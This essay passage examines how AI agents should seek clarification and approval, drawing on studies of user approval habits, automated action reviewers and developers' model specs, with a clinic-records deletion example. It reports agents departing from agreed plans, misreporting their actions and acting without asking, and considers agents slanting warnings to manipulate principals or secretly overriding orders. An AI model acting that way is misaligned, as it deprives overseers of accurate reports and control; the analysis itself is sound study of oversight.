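If the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the user just says "yes" and the probability stays the same, the gain is zero. This rewards the model for raising a quantity very close to r. A second reward taught the model when to ask, and with both rewards it beat the strongest rival method on three sets of questions. However, the developer has to know the right answer in advance to calculate the gain, which is easy for questions about a table or a passage of text but much harder for a manager's order about her own archive.

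Another trained agent, *CLEAT* (2026), asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. That is much better than never asking, but it still failed to ask about roughly one in seven vague instructions.

In a study of software tasks with a simulated user, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that agents' performance often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions, while the burden on the user grew. This may be because an agent asks its most useful questions first. By the tenth, it may be asking about things it could have looked up or that the user doesn't know.

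Users seem to complain more about agents that act without asking than about agents that ask unnecessarily. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of agent failures in Reddit posts. In 4.2% of them, the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 1.2% it asked when it should have carried on. These shares of complaints don't show how often either problem happens, and people are probably more likely to post about lost data than about an unnecessary question.

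### How carefully people approve

Even a well-timed check fails if the principal approves without reading. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its coding agent's requests for permission to run a command. That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% of the commands were fine.

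Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these requests with an automated check. But the result is bad enough to matter even if ordinary users are several times more careful. In the rule for asking, the fall from 17% to 5% is a fall in r. With a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 5, a request is worth making early in the session if the chance of danger is above about 3%, but after 50 requests that threshold rises to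 10%, so each needless request makes later ones less useful.

Users of the same product do reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Some of these rejections are presumably matters of taste, so the figure doesn't show that users would catch a dangerous plan. Still, a plan gives them more to consider than a single command in the middle of a job, which they mostly just click to approve. The manager is more likely to notice a problem if the agent shows her one page before it starts, with the forty odd matches at the top, than if it asks permission for each of 3,000 deletions.

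Approving a plan protects a user only if the agent then keeps to it. In 11.5% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, the agent departed from an expected or agreed course. In another 10.3%, it misreported what it had done, so the user can't rely entirely on its account afterwards.

Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new users, though not necessarily less. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar period, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Experienced users apparently let the agent work and step in when they see something going wrong.

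This is a reasonable way to supervise programming, where a developer can read the code and usually restore an earlier version. It doesn't suit permanent deletions, and it works only if the user notices the problem. In a survey by Mittal and colleagues, 73 experienced users tended to rate more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice.

The agent also sometimes stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments. In a sample of these stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Anthropic's list of main reasons doesn't include the user seeming to be wrong about something, although other categories could include such cases.

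Perhaps few actions need a person's approval. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its models take for business customers and developers are irreversible, though a Claude model made the estimate from limited information. An agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask far less often, and people might then read its requests.

Developers have instead begun to hand approvals to a second AI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version and gives users' habit of approving commands they don't fully understand as one reason for it. Such a reviewer never gets tired, and it may catch an agent that goes beyond its instructions. It is less likely to catch the manager's factual mistake, because OpenAI's reviewer considers the user's intent and approves some risky actions when the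 user has explicitly asked for them, as the manager did here.

### Agents that are nearly always right

Yudkowsky worries about users who stop checking an AI that is right 99% of the time. Over a million instructions, such an AI will misread about 10,000. One that reads 99.999999% correctly will misread 0.01 on average, so there is only about a 1% chance that it misreads any of them. A user could reasonably stop checking the second AI, but she can't easily tell it from the first. If the manager gives her agent 20 instructions a week, one that is right 99% of the time will make a mistake about every five weeks. Most of those mistakes will be trivial, so she could easily go a year without seeing a serious one.

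An agent that misreads fewer instructions can even leave its user with more uncorrected mistakes. Suppose an agent misreads 30 of every 1,000 instructions, and its user is wary and catches 80% of these, so 6 get through. A newer version misreads only 10, but she has come to trust it and catches only 20%, so 8 get through.

These figures also cover only misreadings. If 20 in every 1,000 of her instructions rest on false beliefs, as in the earlier example, she will give 20,000 such instructions in a million, and an agent that reads them all perfectly will prevent none of the resulting harm. Its record may even make things worse, because when it deletes exactly what she mistakenly asked it to delete, she will see another success.

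### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that in agentic work, OpenAI expects the model to fill in details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

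An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec had separate guidelines for voicing concerns. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists one called "Highlight possible misalignments" and another on stating assumptions. OpenAI has since paid more attention to mistaken users. An August 2026 revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A late October revision reorganised the whole document around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's summary, which is reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). That revision also changed the guidance on controlling side effects and telling people about them.

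In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to point out when a course of action seems mistaken, and then to respect the principal's decision. Claude may decline a task it considers sufficiently unethical, but it should be open about declining and shouldn't do something other than what the person asked for unless they want it to.

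The two companies therefore broadly agree that an agent in the clinic should work out what the manager means, tell her about the odd matches and leave the decision about the old records to her. They have differed more over refusals. OpenAI has relied mainly on a ranking of instructions, in which its own rules outrank a user's, while Anthropic leaves more to Claude's ethical judgement. The October revision made harm minimisation one of OpenAI's five values, which may narrow the difference.

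Both documents describe the companies' aims, which their models often don't meet. In *XYEval*, for example, agents that had recognised a problem with a customer's request often didn't mention it.

### When a warning doesn't help

A warning is useful only if the principal can judge it. The manager may not know whether different insurance numbers mean different patients, since people change insurers. If she can't tell a good warning from a bad one, she can either follow them all, which in effect leaves the decisions to the agent, or ignore them all, which makes them useless. The agent can help by giving her evidence she can assess, such as two photographs, which she can compare without knowing anything about databases. It could also suggest someone better placed to judge, such as the doctor who treated both patients.

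Checking with people gets harder as AI systems know more than the people they serve. An agent might predict that merging two databases will cause prescription errors next winter, for reasons that would take the manager a month to understand. Herd hopes that people can question a system closely while it's still only slightly more capable than they are, and keep doing so as it improves. He thinks this could work if AI improves fairly slowly, but accepts that it would be a poor plan if AI improves very fast.

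Some dangers also leave no time for a warning. One reader of Herd's essay points out in a comment that an AI which waits for instructions won't react to a threat that develops too quickly for its principal to give any. The reader thinks Max Harms's design would do better in a conflict between AI systems, because that AI would guess what its principal wanted. But it could guess wrong, with nobody able to correct it. The manager can give instructions in advance for dangers that people can foresee, for example by telling the agent to halt any deletion that affects a record someone opened in the past hour.

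When there are too many actions to check one by one, the agent can group them. If 2,960 pairs of records agree on every field and forty don't, the user can approve the large group with one answer and look at the forty herself. This relies on the agent to sort the pairs correctly, because the user won't look at any pair it wrongly puts in the large group.

A warning can also steer the person who receives it. "Forty of these matches have different insurance numbers" and "You are about to destroy the medical histories of up to forty patients" could describe the same records, but the manager will probably react to them differently. The agent also chooses which facts to mention and which to mention first. Herd worries that an AI might manipulate its principal into situations the AI prefers, even if she had ordered it not to pursue them directly. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* asks models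 to give critical feedback without steering users towards an agenda, but any choice of what to report will have some influence on the user.

An agent may slant its questions and warnings without having bad motives. If its training rewards it for finishing tasks, it may learn to ask questions that people quickly answer with "yes". If its training punishes it for every harmful action, it may learn to make everything sound dangerous. A manager could reduce the risk by deciding beforehand what a warning has to contain, such as the number of records affected, what the agent doesn't know, and the best reason for going ahead. She would then at least notice if one of these was missing.

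### When she insists

If the agent warns the manager properly and she repeats the order, she may know something it doesn't. For example, the clinic's main insurer may have issued new numbers last spring, so many patients have two. In that case the warning was a false alarm, and the agent should go ahead once she has explained.

In the case of the old records, the manager may reply that she now knows about the doctors and still wants the records deleted. The agent should then delete them, because she has stated her informed preference and keeping them would go against it. Her decision may still be a bad one. If the clinic wants protection against its manager's bad decisions, it needs a second person to approve her decisions.

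The woman with the allergy is different because she would be the one harmed and has no say. DWIM gives the agent no reason to refuse for her sake, so the developer has to add one, as Anthropic does when it lets Claude decline.

When the agent declines, the manager loses no control over anything else. The agent tells her that it won't delete the patient's record and leaves the record and her access to it unchanged, so she can delete it herself, ask someone else or replace the agent. The agent would be overriding her if it locked the record, kept a secret copy or falsely reported that it had finished. A secret refusal is especially harmful because she would keep making plans as if the record were gone.

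Declining an instruction has a drawback, because a fully corrigible agent would accept it. But an agent can decline to delete a record by doing nothing, whereas to decline an order to stop, it has to keep acting against its manager's wishes. A developer can therefore allow an agent to refuse to act but forbid it to refuse to stop, so that the manager can still halt it if its judgement goes wrong.

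Declining also doesn't guarantee that the patient is safe, since the manager may delete the record by hand. If only the agent knows how to operate the clinic's archive, the manager can't do that, and every refusal becomes a veto. Keeping at least one staff member who can do the job without the agent would prevent this.
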